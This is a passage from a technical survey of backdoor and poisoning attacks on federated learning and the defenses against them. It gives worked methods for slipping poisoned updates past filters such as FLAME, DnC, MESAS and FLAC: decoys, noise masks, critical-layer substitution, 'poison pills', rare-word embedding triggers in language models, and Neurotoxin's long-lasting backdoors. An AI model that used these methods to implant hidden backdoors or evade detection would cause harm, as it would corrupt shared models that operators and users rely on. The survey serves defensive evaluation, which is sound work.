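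The attack in the remaining test did defeat the clustering step. The attacker controlled 80 of 200 clients and gave each a random share of poisoned data, between 5% and 20%, so that the malicious models filled the gap between honest models and heavily poisoned ones. With clustering as the only defense, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time. The reported detection rates imply that the server accepted all 80 malicious updates and only about 40 of the 120 honest ones, so the malicious share rose from 40% of submitted updates to about 67% of accepted ones.

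Full FLAME still reduced the backdoor success rate to 0%, although its clustering step did almost as badly. Nguyen and colleagues explain that malicious updates close to honest ones have less effect, so the noise can remove what is left. That is plausible for this task, but the attacker varied only its amount of poisoned data and did not search for the most harmful update that would survive all of FLAME's steps.

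FLAME also fails once malicious clients are in the majority, as its design implies. At exactly half, it accepted every update. When a server samples its clients, malicious ones can make up half the sample by chance. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 10 at random, at least five will be malicious in about one round in 40. Nguyen and colleagues varied participation, but they picked 60 to 90 clients from a population with 25 malicious ones, so the attacker never reached half. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, found hidden failures in leading defenses under realistic client participation.

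### DeepSight and Divide-and-Conquer

DeepSight, a defense from 2022, tries to infer what each client trained on. A client inserting a backdoor often trains on an unusual mix of labels, with many examples of the target class. This affects the model's last layer, where each output corresponds to a label. The server measures how strongly each client's update changes each output and compares the models' predictions on random inputs. It clusters the models by these measurements, discards clusters in which many models seem to have been trained on a narrow mix of labels, and clips the remaining updates. An attacker can make its clients harder to identify by giving them more varied training data.

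Divide-and-Conquer, or DnC, is the spectral defense that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed alongside their 2021 attacks. The server picks a random subset of the parameters, because computing with all of them would be too expensive, and subtracts the average update μ from each update. It then finds the direction v along which the results vary most, called the top singular direction, and gives each update a score:

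s_i = ((g_i − μ) · v)²

The server discards the updates with the highest scores, in proportion to the number of malicious clients it expects. It repeats this with other random subsets and averages only the updates it kept every time.

Suppose four honest clients send (5, 1), (5, −1), (6, 0) and (4, 0), and an attacker sends (5, 8). The average is (5, 1.6), and the updates vary most in the vertical direction. The attacker's score is 6.4², or about 41, while the highest honest score is about 7. If the server discards the update with the highest score, it removes the attacker's.

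Now suppose the attacker has a second client, which sends (25, 0) as a decoy, and the server discards two updates. The decoy makes the main direction horizontal. It scores about 280, while the honest update (4, 0) scores 17.5 and the poisoned update (5, 8) scores 15.6. The server discards the decoy and that honest update, and keeps the poisoned one.

This decoy works because it is so long. If the server first clips updates to a length of 10, the decoy becomes (10, 0), the main direction is again close to vertical, and the poisoned update gets the highest score by far. The server should therefore apply a norm bound before a spectral filter, and a test should include attackers who sacrifice some of their clients as decoys.

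### Hiding among honest updates

An attacker can also place its updates inside the honest group. Suppose every update has length 1 and any two honest updates have a cosine similarity of k. Each honest update then has a component of length √k in a direction that all honest clients share. The remaining component, of length √(1 − k), is specific to that client and at right angles to the other honest clients' remaining components.

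If a malicious update has a component of length c in the shared direction, its cosine similarity with every honest update is c√k. To match the similarity between honest updates, k, it needs c = √k, which leaves a component of length √(1 − k) for poison. That length is 0.45 when k = 0.8, 0.71 when k = 0.5, and 0.89 when k = 0.2. Non-IID data lowers k, so the attacker can use a larger poison component even if the server applies the same rule.

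Having multiple attackers complicates this, because clients that push toward the same backdoor resemble each other. The table shows some of the options when k = 0.5.

| What each attacker sends | Cosine with honest updates | Cosine with other attackers | Length of shared poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost pure poison | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Identical updates that match the honest group | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
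| Updates that match the honest group, with individual noise | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

FLAME should reject updates that are almost pure poison as long as most clients are honest. It does not penalize updates for being too similar, so identical malicious updates can pass if they match the honest group. FoolsGold does penalize clients whose updates resemble each other. Attackers can reduce the resemblance by adding different noise to each update, but because the length of each update is fixed, this leaves less room for the shared poison. If the noise adds up to zero across the attackers' clients and the server accepts all of their updates, the noise cancels out in the average.

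*3DFed*, a paper by Li, Ye and colleagues from the 2023 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, combines these methods. The attacker trains the backdoor with a loss that keeps the model close to honest ones, adds noise masks so that the malicious models differ from each other, and submits decoy models. The attacker doesn't need to know the defense. It plants small indicators in its models and checks the next shared model for them to learn whether the server accepted the updates, then adjusts the strength of each method. Li and colleagues report that the full attack evaded DeepSight, FoolsGold, FLAME, FLDetector and RFLBAT, a filter that also analyzes the main directions of variation.

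*Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) describes how the noise masks worked against FLShield, another defense that clusters models by cosine distance. The malicious models ended up in several clusters. In most rounds the filter removed only some of them, and the rest inserted the backdoor.

### Optimized attacks on four defenses

Yang and colleagues tested how well attacks work when they solve for the defense's constraint directly. Their backdoor attacks start with model replacement, divided equally among the malicious clients, and then move each poisoned update toward the honest average until it meets the conditions described earlier for FLAME or MDAM. The search takes at most five steps in their experiments. A generic version, for attackers who do not know the defense, keeps the straight-line distance between each malicious update and the honest updates within the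 largest distance between any two honest updates. Attackers who cannot see the honest updates estimate them by training on their own clean data.

The table shows backdoor success rates on IID CIFAR-10 data. The comparison attack, DBA, does not adapt to the defense. It splits the trigger into pieces and gives one to each malicious client.

| Defense | Attack | 5% malicious | 10% malicious | 20% malicious |
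|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | DBA | 13% | 18% | 27% |
| FLAME | Built for FLAME, honest updates known | 75% | 79% | 79% |
| FLAME | Generic, honest updates unknown | 50% | 54% | 63% |
| MDAM | DBA | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| MDAM | Built for MDAM, honest updates known | 14% | 67% | 81% |
| MDAM | Generic, honest updates unknown | 8% | 43% | 80% |
| FLDetector | Generic, honest updates unknown | 25% | 72% | 84% |

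Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. With only 2% of clients malicious, the attack built for FLAME still succeeded 65% of the time, so these failures do not require an attacker who controls nearly half the clients. Against FLDetector, malicious clients had about the same suspicion scores as honest ones, so the clustering step could not separate the two groups.

MDAM resisted the attack designed against it when few clients were malicious. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack succeeded 1% of the time with 10% of clients malicious, but 99% of the time with 20%. Testing only up to 10% would have missed this failure.

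The results for FLAME are hard to reconcile with the original ones, in which noise removed the backdoor even after clustering failed. Yang and colleagues include noise in their pseudocode for FLAME but do not list its level among their settings. Too little noise might explain part of the difference. So might a stronger attack, since their attacker optimized its updates instead of just varying its poisoned data. Settling the question would require running the optimized attack at several noise levels and reporting accuracy at each.

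These backdoor attacks succeeded where an untargeted attack based on Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's method had failed completely, though Yang and colleagues give no figures for the untargeted attack. It probably failed because untargeted attackers have to push against the direction that honest updates share, which is also why a cosine threshold constrains them most. Krauß and Dmitrienko similarly found that FLAME identified every malicious client in three simple untargeted attacks but let a backdoor through. However, those untargeted attacks did not adapt to FLAME, and one that stays consistent from round to round, such as PoisonedFL, is a harder test.

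Yang and colleagues used an untargeted attack against centered clipping. With a clipping bound of 10 and 10% of clients malicious, the attack raised the test error rate on CIFAR-10 from 0.34 to 0.89. On non-IID FEMNIST, the server also used bucketing, which averages random groups of updates before clipping and is meant to help with uneven data. With 5% of clients malicious, the attack still raised the error rate from 0.08 to 0.90.

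Against clipping, an attacker can do more damage by exceeding the bound than by staying within it. On Fashion-MNIST with 20% of clients malicious, updates built to fit the bound of 10 raised the error rate from 0.16 to 0.60, while updates built for a bound of 1,000 raised it to 0.90. The attack shifts every entry of an honest update by the same amount in the direction opposite its sign, and clipping keeps the direction of the result however large the shift is. In the earlier example with the honest update (3, 4) and a bound of 5, an attacker that stays within the bound sends (−4, −3), which has a cosine similarity of −0.96 with the honest update. An attacker that instead subtracts 1,000 from each entry sends (−997, −996), which clipping reduces to about (−3.5, −3.5), with a cosine similarity of −0.99.

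A bound of 0.1 limited the damage on Fashion-MNIST, but with that bound the CIFAR-10 model learned almost nothing even without an attack. The rule in these experiments limits each update's distance from zero, whereas the original centered clipping limits its distance from an estimate carried over from earlier rounds. The results are therefore better evidence about ordinary norm bounds than about the original method.

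### When the filter strengthens the attack

Krauß and Dmitrienko tested FLAME on IID CIFAR-10 data with 20 clients, 9 of them malicious. The shared model trained for 50 rounds without an attacker, then for one round with poisoning. The attackers added a pixel pattern to 10% of their images. The backdoor succeeded 79% of the time with FLAME, compared with 43% with plain averaging. Raising the share of poisoned images to 30% increased the success rate with FLAME to 88%, and scaling the updates as well increased it to 91%.

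FLAME almost doubled the backdoor's success rate because it removed honest clients. The paper's results for a simpler filter, which ran HDBSCAN on the same cosine distances, show how this can happen. That filter classified only 10% of the clients correctly. Its error rates imply that it accepted all nine malicious updates and two of the eleven honest ones. These 11 accepted updates are the smallest majority of 20, so the malicious updates probably formed a dense core, and the algorithm added the two nearest honest updates to reach the minimum cluster size. Filtering therefore raised the malicious share of the updates from 45% to 82%.

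A malicious share of 45% is extreme, and the attack might fail at 20%. But attackers can succeed without looking honest if they resemble each other more than the honest clients do and are grouped with enough honest clients to form a majority. Uneven data across clients should make this easier.

The results on non-IID data are mixed. When each client's data favored one class (q = 0.5) and the attackers scaled their updates, FLAME reduced the backdoor success rate from 64% to 50%. When each client had a random selection of classes in random amounts, so that some clients had no examples of a class, the backdoor succeeded 77% of the time with plain averaging, 79% with FLAME and 82% with FLTrust.

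Nguyen and colleagues had found that FLAME stopped detecting poisoned models when data was very uneven, but that the backdoor success rate stayed at 0% because FLAME added more noise. Accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. In their test, 20% of clients were malicious, less than half the share in the later test. With 5% of clients malicious, Yang and colleagues' attack on FLAME reached a success rate of 89% on naturally uneven FEMNIST data, compared with 75% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on Fashion-MNIST. The datasets and models also differ in other ways, so the uneven data may explain only part of the gap. Zhuang and colleagues also got past FLAME by poisoning only a few layers.

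### Measuring several things at once

MESAS, Krauß and Dmitrienko's own defense, is an attempt to close the gaps that a single measurement leaves. The server computes six quantities for each local model, both for the whole model and for each layer:

- the cosine distance from the shared model
- the Euclidean distance from the shared model
- COUNT, the number of parameters that increased during training
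- the variance of the parameters
- the largest change in any parameter
- the smallest change that is not zero.

An attacker who adjusts a model to pass one check can make it fail another. Suppose the shared model is (10, 0) and two clients return the models (10, 1) and (10, −1). Both are equally far from the shared model in angle and in straight-line distance, but COUNT is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

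For each quantity, the server finds the median and checks whether the values above it are spread in the same way as the values below it. Three statistical tests compare the means, variances and overall distributions of the two sides, and a further rule checks for extreme values. If any test finds a significant difference, the server splits the values into two clusters and removes the clients in the smaller one. It repeats the process until no test finds a difference. Unlike FLAME, MESAS should therefore remove no clients when it detects nothing unusual.

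In the default experiment, the backdoor succeeded 79% of the time against FLAME but only 1.9% of the time against MESAS, the same rate as when the server averaged only honest updates. With the random selection of classes, the rate against MESAS was 2.4%. But MESAS sometimes rejected many honest clients. It rejected 81% of them in a test with a clean-label backdoor, which leaves the poisoned images correctly labeled.

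Krauß and Dmitrienko also attacked MESAS adaptively. They matched honest clients' values for both distances and for the largest and smallest changes. In a few experiments they matched the variance too, but accuracy fell sharply. They never matched COUNT. This test is much stronger evidence than one with old attacks, though Krauß and Dmitrienko designed the defense themselves. Their later AutoAdapt experiments did not include MESAS.

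The failure to match COUNT may be due more to the method of attack than to the strength of the defense. COUNT depends on the sign of each change, and the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so ordinary training has no gradient to follow when adjusting it. An attacker could replace the sign function with a smooth curve during training, or correct COUNT afterwards. If COUNT is 50,000 too low in a model with 11 million parameters, the attacker can turn the 50,000 smallest decreases into increases of the same size. This leaves the Euclidean distance from the shared model unchanged and should hardly affect the model's behavior. An operator should test both methods before relying on COUNT.

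### Clustering at two levels

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer* (2025), use fewer measurements but two kinds of clustering. Their defense, FLAC, defines the distance between clients i and j as

H_ij = a · (1 − cos(w_i, w_j)) + (1 − a) · (1 − cos(v_i, v_j))

Here w_i is client i's model, with extra weight on the last layer, v_i is the change in that model over three rounds, and a is a number between 0 and 1.

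For the coarse clustering, the server connects all the clients in a tree with the smallest total distance, cuts the longest link, and flags the tighter of the two groups. This assumes attackers resemble each other more than honest clients do. For the fine clustering, the server runs DBSCAN, a relative of HDBSCAN with a fixed distance threshold, and flags the group with the highest variance. It removes every client that either method flags, then clips the remaining models. Honest clients train with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter, because this makes their training more stable and the attackers easier to identify.

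The two kinds of clustering caught partly different attackers. On one set of electricity-use data, the tree identified 170 malicious submissions and DBSCAN identified 165, with 122 caught by both and 213 caught in total. Across eight time-series datasets, average accuracy under attack fell from 63% to 40% without the tree and to 50% without DBSCAN. It fell to 47% when clients trained with ordinary gradient descent instead of Adam, so much of the benefit came from how the clients trained.

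Yuan and colleagues tested FLAC against existing attacks, including 3DFed, but not against an attack built to defeat FLAC. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary inputs was 89% with no attack, 44% under 3DFed with no defense, and 88% under 3DFed with FLAC. These figures don't measure how often the backdoor works. A successful backdoor should leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so the drop to 44% suggests that 3DFed was not working as a stealthy backdoor in this setup. The recovery to 88% is therefore only weak evidence that FLAC stops stealthy backdoors.

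An adaptive test of FLAC could start with its assumptions. Attackers who add individual noise can make their group looser than the honest one, and the tree step would then flag honest clients. The server also skips the clustering if it has flagged more than half of the clients, on the grounds that such a large attack is unrealistic. In a round with 20 clients, an attacker who gets any 11 of them flagged, honest or not, disables the filter and faces only the clipping.

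## Testing with changes confined to a few layers or coordinates

Most of the checks described so far reduce an update with millions of entries to a few numbers, such as its length or its cosine similarity to other updates. Because these numbers summarize the whole update, an attacker can poison a small part of it and leave the rest honest.

### Why a whole-update score can miss the change

Suppose an honest update has 1,000,000 entries, each of size 0.001, so its length is 1. The attacker copies it and reverses the sign of 10,000 entries, or 1% of them, which leaves the length unchanged. The cosine similarity between the two updates is 0.98, because the unchanged entries contribute 0.99 and the reversed ones contribute −0.01. The similarity computed over only the reversed entries is −1.

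Honest updates differ from one another by much more than this. If two honest updates typically have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and that similarity is spread evenly over the entries, the altered update has a similarity of about 0.49 to the others. Scoring a random half of the entries would not help, because about 1% of that half is altered too.

The attacker still cannot make the altered entries as large as it likes:

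| Change to 1% of the entries | Length of the update | Cosine with the honest update |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Reversed and tripled | 1.04 | 0.92 |
| Reversed and multiplied by 10 | 1.41 | 0.63 |

Concentrating the change in a few entries does not allow a larger total change either. If the update's length stays the same, a cosine similarity of 0.98 allows a difference of length 0.2, however it is distributed. Spreading that difference over all the entries changes each by 0.0002, a fifth of its honest size, while concentrating it in 1% of them changes each of those by 0.002, twice its honest size. Concentration helps the attacker only if the backdoor depends on particular entries, and the attacker has to find out which.

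### Finding the layers a backdoor depends on

Zhuang and colleagues search for them one layer at a time. A malicious client trains the shared model on clean data to get a clean copy, then trains that copy further on poisoned data to get a backdoored one. It compares the two with a method called layer substitution analysis:

1. It replaces one layer of the backdoored copy with the same layer from the clean copy and measures how far the backdoor success rate falls. It does this for every layer and ranks the layers by the size of the fall.
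2. It inserts backdoored layers into the clean copy in that order, until the success rate reaches 95% of the fully backdoored copy's.

The inserted layers are the backdoor-critical layers. The second step is necessary because a backdoor may depend on several layers together.

ResNet-18, a common image network, has 62 layers, counting weights and biases separately. The search found between 4 and 10 critical ones, depending on the training settings. The last layer was always critical for fixed-pattern triggers. For a trigger that applied a photo filter to the whole image, the critical layers were three convolutional layers, and the last layer was not among them. A defense that examines only the last layer, as FoolsGold does, could miss such a backdoor.

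A change confined to a few layers can still cover most of a model's parameters. In a small five-layer network for Fashion-MNIST, the backdoor depended on the weights of a single layer, but that layer holds about 98% of the network's parameters, going by the layer sizes in the paper.

### Building an update around the critical layers

The attacker next assembles a model to send. Let m be a critical layer from the backdoored copy, and a the average of the same layer over the honest models that the attacker's own clients have trained. For a stealth setting λ between 0 and 1, the attacker submits

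critical layers: λm + (1 − λ)a

all other layers: a

With λ = 1, the critical layers are fully backdoored, and smaller values mix in more of the honest average. Zhuang and colleagues used λ = 1 on CIFAR-10 but 0.5 for the small network on Fashion-MNIST. On that network, FLAME detected the attack when λ was above 0.6, and the distance-based filter Multi-Krum detected it above 0.7.

The attacker then runs its own copy of the server's check, using models it trained honestly in place of the other clients' updates. If the check rejects the crafted model, the attacker removes critical layers from the attack until the model passes. An attacker who does not know the defense can run a strict filter such as FLAME or Multi-Krum instead.

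Filling the other layers with averages and removing layers each led the server to accept more malicious updates. On ResNet-18 with non-IID data, it accepted 52% of them when the attacker did neither, 76% with averaging alone, 66% with layer removal alone and 93% with both. But the backdoor success rate was at least 87% in all four cases, so rejecting about half of the malicious updates gave almost no protection.

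### Results with 10% malicious clients

The main experiments had 100 clients, 10 of them malicious. Each round, the server picked nine benign clients and one malicious one. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data, FLAME accepted 93% of the malicious updates and only 59% of the benign ones, for both ResNet-18 and VGG19.

An update built mostly from an average lies nearer the middle of the group than a typical honest one, which explains why FLAME accepted it more often. Given the acceptance rates, FLAME must have kept about 6.3 of the 10 updates per round on average, just above the majority it has to keep. The malicious share rose from 10% of submitted updates to about 15% of accepted ones.

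The table shows backdoor success rates on non-IID CIFAR-10, averaged over rounds. In the plain attack, the malicious client trains on images with a small square in one corner and sends the result unmodified.

| Defense | VGG19, plain | VGG19, critical layers | ResNet-18, plain | ResNet-18, critical layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 84% | 71% | 89% |
| Multi-Krum | 8% | 76% | 4% | 90% |
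| FLAME | 8% | 61% | 7% | 90% |
| FLTrust | 67% | 65% | 76% | 72% |

The layer attack succeeded against Multi-Krum and FLAME, where the plain attack failed. Under FLTrust, the plain backdoor did about as well as the layer attack, so those results provide little evidence about the effect of concentrating changes. They do add to the evidence that a trust score lets through updates from ordinary training on poisoned data. FLTrust let these updates through even though Zhuang and colleagues gave it 300 root examples instead of the original 100. The layer attack's results under FLTrust varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points over five runs.

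Under FLAME, accuracy on ordinary images was lower with this attack than with the plain attack, at 57% versus 63% for VGG19 and 71% versus 76% for ResNet-18. An operator who knew what accuracy to expect might notice a gap of five or six points, though uneven client data could also explain it.

To test whether the choice of layers mattered, the researchers had the attacker alter the same number of randomly chosen non-critical layers. On IID data, FLAME accepted 98.5% of these updates, but the backdoor succeeded only 3.4% of the time on VGG19, compared with 84% for the critical layers. Getting updates accepted is therefore not enough for the backdoor to work. On ResNet-18, however, random layers still gave a 46% success rate, so in some networks the attacker does not have to choose layers very precisely.

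The attack also failed when the attacker took part too rarely. It worked when 2% of clients were malicious, which put the attacker in one round out of five, but not when 1% were, which put it in one out of ten. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that averaging with honest updates cancels the backdoor between the attacker's rounds.

### When confinement is unnecessary or insufficient

Defenses can still catch an attack that changes few parameters. Zhuang and colleagues also tested an older attack that replaces a narrow path through the network, about 3% of its parameters, with a subnetwork that recognizes the trigger. It succeeded about 97% of the time under plain averaging but less than 5% of the time under FLAME and Multi-Krum, because the changed parameters were too far from their honest values (as in the last row of the first table above).

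An attacker can also defeat FLAME without confining its changes to a few layers. In another test on ResNet-18 with IID data, the attacker trained the whole model with a penalty on its distance from the shared model. With a moderate penalty, FLAME accepted 66% of the malicious updates and the backdoor succeeded 94% of the time, slightly more often than with the layer attack. With a penalty weighted 999 to 1 over the attack loss, FLAME accepted 85% of the malicious updates, but the backdoor succeeded only 4% of the time. Multi-Krum rejected all the malicious updates at every penalty strength tested, so the layer attack had a clear advantage only against Multi-Krum.

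Targeting the critical layers also helped the attacker against RLR, a defense based on the sign of each change. If too few clients agree on whether a parameter should go up or down, the server moves it the opposite way. On the small Fashion-MNIST network, this reduced the layer attack's success rate to zero. The attacker then reversed its changes to the critical layers before sending them, so that the server's rule restored the backdoor. This raised the average success rate to 66% on non-IID data. On the two large networks, RLR had not stopped even the plain attack.

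### Retraining the inserted layers

A backdoor may weaken when the attacker moves a backdoored layer in among clean layers, because the layer then receives different inputs from those it was trained on. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the Layer Smoothing Attack. After inserting the critical layers into the clean copy, the attacker freezes all the other layers and trains the inserted ones on poisoned data for a few more passes. The attacker then mixes in the honest average as before.

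In a setup like Zhuang and colleagues', with 10% of clients malicious, the attack achieved a 97% backdoor success rate against FLAME on ResNet-18. FLAME accepted 89.5% of the malicious updates and 59% of the benign ones. The attacker searched for critical layers only once every five rounds, which reduced computation with little loss of effectiveness.

The improvement over the earlier layer attack is less certain. When Foroughi and colleagues ran that attack themselves, FLAME accepted only 57% of its updates on ResNet-18, compared with the 93% that Zhuang and colleagues measured. The 97% also comes from a best run, while the figures for the plain attack match Zhuang and colleagues' averages to two decimals, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Zhuang and colleagues had reported a peak of 95% for their attack in the same setting, so the gain from retraining may be small.

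Results elsewhere were mixed. Under FLTrust, the new attack reached 96% on ResNet-18, compared with 76% for a plain backdoor. On VGG19, it reached only 71%, compared with 67% for the plain backdoor. Under FLAME, it reached 66% on the small network, where the critical layer holds most of the parameters.

### Packing untargeted attacks into a small subnetwork

An attacker can also concentrate an untargeted attack. Guo and colleagues do this with what they call a poison pill, a narrow subnetwork that runs from the model's input to its output. The attacker builds and sends it in three stages:

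1. It picks a random starting point in the first layer and follows the strongest connections from layer to layer. The pill has a single unit or channel in each layer, except for the last two, where it has one for each class.
2. It runs an existing attack, but keeps only the changes that fall inside the pill.
3. It inserts the pill into an estimate of the average honest update, gradually cuts the connections between the pill and the rest of the network, and adjusts the sizes of both parts to bring the cosine similarity and distance close to honest values.

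In the four-layer network used for Fashion-MNIST, the pill contains 278 of about 140,000 weights, or 0.2%, based on Guo and colleagues' layer sizes. Cutting the surrounding connections affects roughly another tenth of the weights. The attacker also compares the pill with the server's next update and searches for a new pill if the two differ too much.

The experiments tested four known attacks, packed into pills, against nine aggregation rules. The attacker did not know which rule the server used. The table shows the highest test error rate among the four attacks on IID CIFAR-10, with 20% of the 30 clients malicious. Bulyan selects updates with Krum and then applies a trimmed mean.

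| Rule | No attack | Strongest original attack | Strongest attack with a pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| FLTrust | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Bulyan | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Median | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| DnC | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| FLDetector | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| FLAME | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.87 |

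FLAME had withstood the untargeted attacks in earlier tests, but those changed the whole update. When an attack originally built for Krum was confined to a "pill", a small part of the update, it raised FLAME's error rate to 0.87, close to the 0.90 of random guessing. Under plain averaging, using a pill made three of the four attacks more damaging. It weakened the attack that was strongest without a pill, which reverses and rescales the update, lowering the error rate from 0.89 to 0.73.

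DnC, the spectral filter, resisted the attacks best. On non-IID data its error rate rose from 0.46 to at most 0.58, while FLAME's again reached 0.87. A plausible reason is that the six malicious clients altered the same weights in the same way, which created the kind of strong common direction of variation that DnC detects. The attackers did not try to disguise that direction with decoys or individual noise, so the result does not show how well DnC would resist an attacker who knows about it.

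The other results are limited in two ways. The models were poor even without an attack, with error rates of 0.44 to 0.55 on a dataset where plain averaging achieved 0.16 in Cao and colleagues' tests. The damage also depended heavily on the share of malicious clients. On IID Fashion-MNIST, FLTrust's error rate was 0.10 without an attack. The pill raised it to only 0.14 with 10% of clients malicious, but to as much as 0.58 with 20%.

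Guo and colleagues report that a defense designed with full knowledge of their method also failed. The defense combined cosine similarity with distance, the two measures that the attacker adjusts the pill to satisfy.

### Changing the representation of a few rare words

In language models, an attacker can change even fewer parameters by altering only the embeddings of a few triggers. An embedding is the row of numbers that represents a word or word fragment. Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, use meaningless fragments such as "cf" and "mn" as triggers. The malicious client first trains the model normally, then changes only the triggers' embeddings until the model gives any text containing them the attacker's chosen label. When the task is to sort news text into 20 categories, the client changes three embeddings of 768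 numbers each in a model with about 66 million parameters.

Honest clients' data almost never contains these fragments, so their updates to the same rows are close to zero and do not undo the change. But honest training keeps changing the rest of the model, so an embedding that works in one round may fail in a later one. The attacker therefore trains the embeddings against shared models from earlier rounds as well as the current one, a technique that Yoo and Kwak call gradient ensembling.

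On the news task, with 1% of clients malicious, the final backdoor success rate was 87% to 98%, depending on how uneven the data was. Gradient ensembling accounted for 3 to 10 percentage points of this. On the simpler task of classifying sentences as positive or negative, the rate exceeded 90% with 0.1% of clients malicious. The simulation modeled this by having one attacker take part every 100 rounds, or about twice in the whole run. The attack also worked on a model that writes headlines, though it needed more malicious clients. With 5% of clients malicious, the model produced the attacker's chosen headline word for word 85% of the time.

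Yoo and Kwak chose a norm bound that did not reduce ordinary accuracy, and the backdoor was nearly as strong as without the bound. Tighter bounds weakened the backdoor but also reduced accuracy. Checking each submitted model's accuracy on clean text could not reveal the attack, because clean text does not contain the triggers.

The coordinate-wise median stopped the backdoor. If nine honest clients send values near zero for an entry and one attacker sends a large one, the median stays near zero. The backdoor became noticeably stronger only when the malicious share reached 20%. The median made training take four to five times as long, even though it covered only the embeddings. Multi-Krum also prevented the backdoor when fewer than 10% of clients were malicious, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

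The attack's own designers reported these good results for two old rules. The results apply to entries that honest clients leave unchanged. An attacker can shift the median further on entries where honest values vary widely, as the untargeted attacks on it have shown.

### Avoiding the coordinates that honest clients change most

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) applies the same idea to parameters of any kind. Most of the length of an honest update comes from a small number of entries. The attacker finds the entries that changed most in the server's last update and sets its own changes to them to zero at every training step. Excluding only a small percentage of entries worked best in the experiments, so the poisoned changes still cover most of the model.

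An attacker can make a backdoor last longer by changing only coordinates that honest training barely moves. Suppose honest training moves one coordinate by 0.1 per round and another by 0.001, and the attacker shifts each by 0.5. If honest training pushes both back, it can erase the first shift in 5 rounds but needs 500 for the second.

Zhang and colleagues measured a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the attacker leaves during which the success rate stays above 50%. The main task was predicting the next word in Reddit posts, with 8,000 clients and 10 picked per round. The server used the tightest norm bound that did not interfere with honest training. After one attacker had taken part in 80 rounds, the lifespans were:

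| Trigger | Ordinary backdoor | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Three words | 78 rounds | 123 rounds |
| Two words | 54 rounds | 93 rounds |
| One common word | 32 rounds | 122 rounds |

The largest gain was for the single common word, because honest clients use it constantly, so their updates quickly overwrite an ordinary backdoor. A test that ends when the attacker leaves would not show this difference.

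Noise hurt Neurotoxin more than it hurt the ordinary attack. In a separate test with a weaker attacker, adding a little noise on the server cut the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor from 70 rounds to 41, and the ordinary backdoor's from 17 to 13. Zhang and colleagues explain that honest updates already disturb the parameters an ordinary backdoor uses, while Neurotoxin relies on parameters that honest updates change less, so the same noise makes a bigger relative difference. Neurotoxin's backdoor still lasted about three times as long as the ordinary one under noise. However, a tight norm bound of 1.0 almost eliminated Neurotoxin in Qin and colleagues' later test on CIFAR-10.

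### Scoring each layer separately

If an attack poisons only a few layers, the server can check each layer separately. Zhuang and colleagues tested this with a version of Multi-Krum that selects the closest updates for each layer and averages only those. The table shows backdoor success rates on CIFAR-10 under standard and per-layer Multi-Krum.

| Model and data | Multi-Krum on the whole model | Multi-Krum on each layer |
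|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, IID | 95% | 87% |
| VGG19, IID | 94% | 95% |
| ResNet-18, non-IID | 90% | 52% |
| VGG19, non-IID | 76% | 64% |

The layer-by-layer version helped on non-IID data, but the attack still succeeded at least 52% of the time. On ResNet-18, the malicious last layer was clearly far from the honest ones, but the critical convolutional layers were close to their honest counterparts and passed the check. Those layers alone carried enough of the backdoor for the attack to work. An attacker who planned for separate layer checks could presumably do better, for instance by using a smaller λ in the last layer only.

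Checking more layers also creates more false alarms. If each of 62 layers in an honest update independently has a 1% chance of looking suspicious, about 46% of honest updates will have at least one suspicious layer. A server that rejects the whole client over one suspicious layer would lose nearly half of its honest contributors. Layer-wise Multi-Krum avoids this by discarding only the suspicious layer, but it also keeps the rest of a malicious update.

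Krauß and Dmitrienko's defense MESAS applies six measurements to each layer as well as to the whole model. Nobody has published a test of it against an attack on critical layers. AutoAdapt met 26 of 28 per-layer distance constraints at once, which suggests that such checks will not be enough.

### Applying only the largest changes

*SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar et al., 2021) limits poisoning without trying to identify malicious clients. It clips each client's update, combines the updates, and applies only the k largest entries of the result to the shared model, discarding the rest along with any poison in them. Selecting these entries requires only the combined update, so this step is compatible with secure aggregation, but the clipping must be enforced separately.

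SparseFed weakened Neurotoxin but did not stop it completely in a test on the Reddit task, although it looks like a direct counter because it keeps exactly the entries that Neurotoxin avoids. Neurotoxin's backdoor still lasted longer than the ordinary one. The test appears in the Neurotoxin paper, which SparseFed's lead author co-wrote.

A poisoned entry can survive when the server keeps only the largest entries of the average update. For example, if nine honest clients each send (0.5, 0.3, 0.02, 0.01) and one attacker sends (0, 0, 4, 0), the third entry averages about 0.42 and the second 0.27. A server that keeps the two largest entries therefore keeps the poisoned third entry and drops the second. If the server first clips updates to a length of 1, the third entry averages only about 0.12 and is dropped instead.

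The protection therefore depends on both the norm bound and k. In a real model, the smallest entry that the server keeps may be tiny, and an attacker has the best chance of exceeding it by putting its whole norm budget into a few entries that honest clients barely change. Neurotoxin does not test this weakness because it spreads its changes widely. The rare-word attack would be a harder test because it concentrates its poison in a few thousand such entries.

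## Measuring how much harm fits inside the limits

An attacker who weakens an update to get it past a check gives up some of the damage it could have done. If it has to give up nearly everything, the check works even when the server accepts every malicious update. A trade-off curve describes this exchange:

H(a) = the greatest harm from any update that the server accepts with probability at least a

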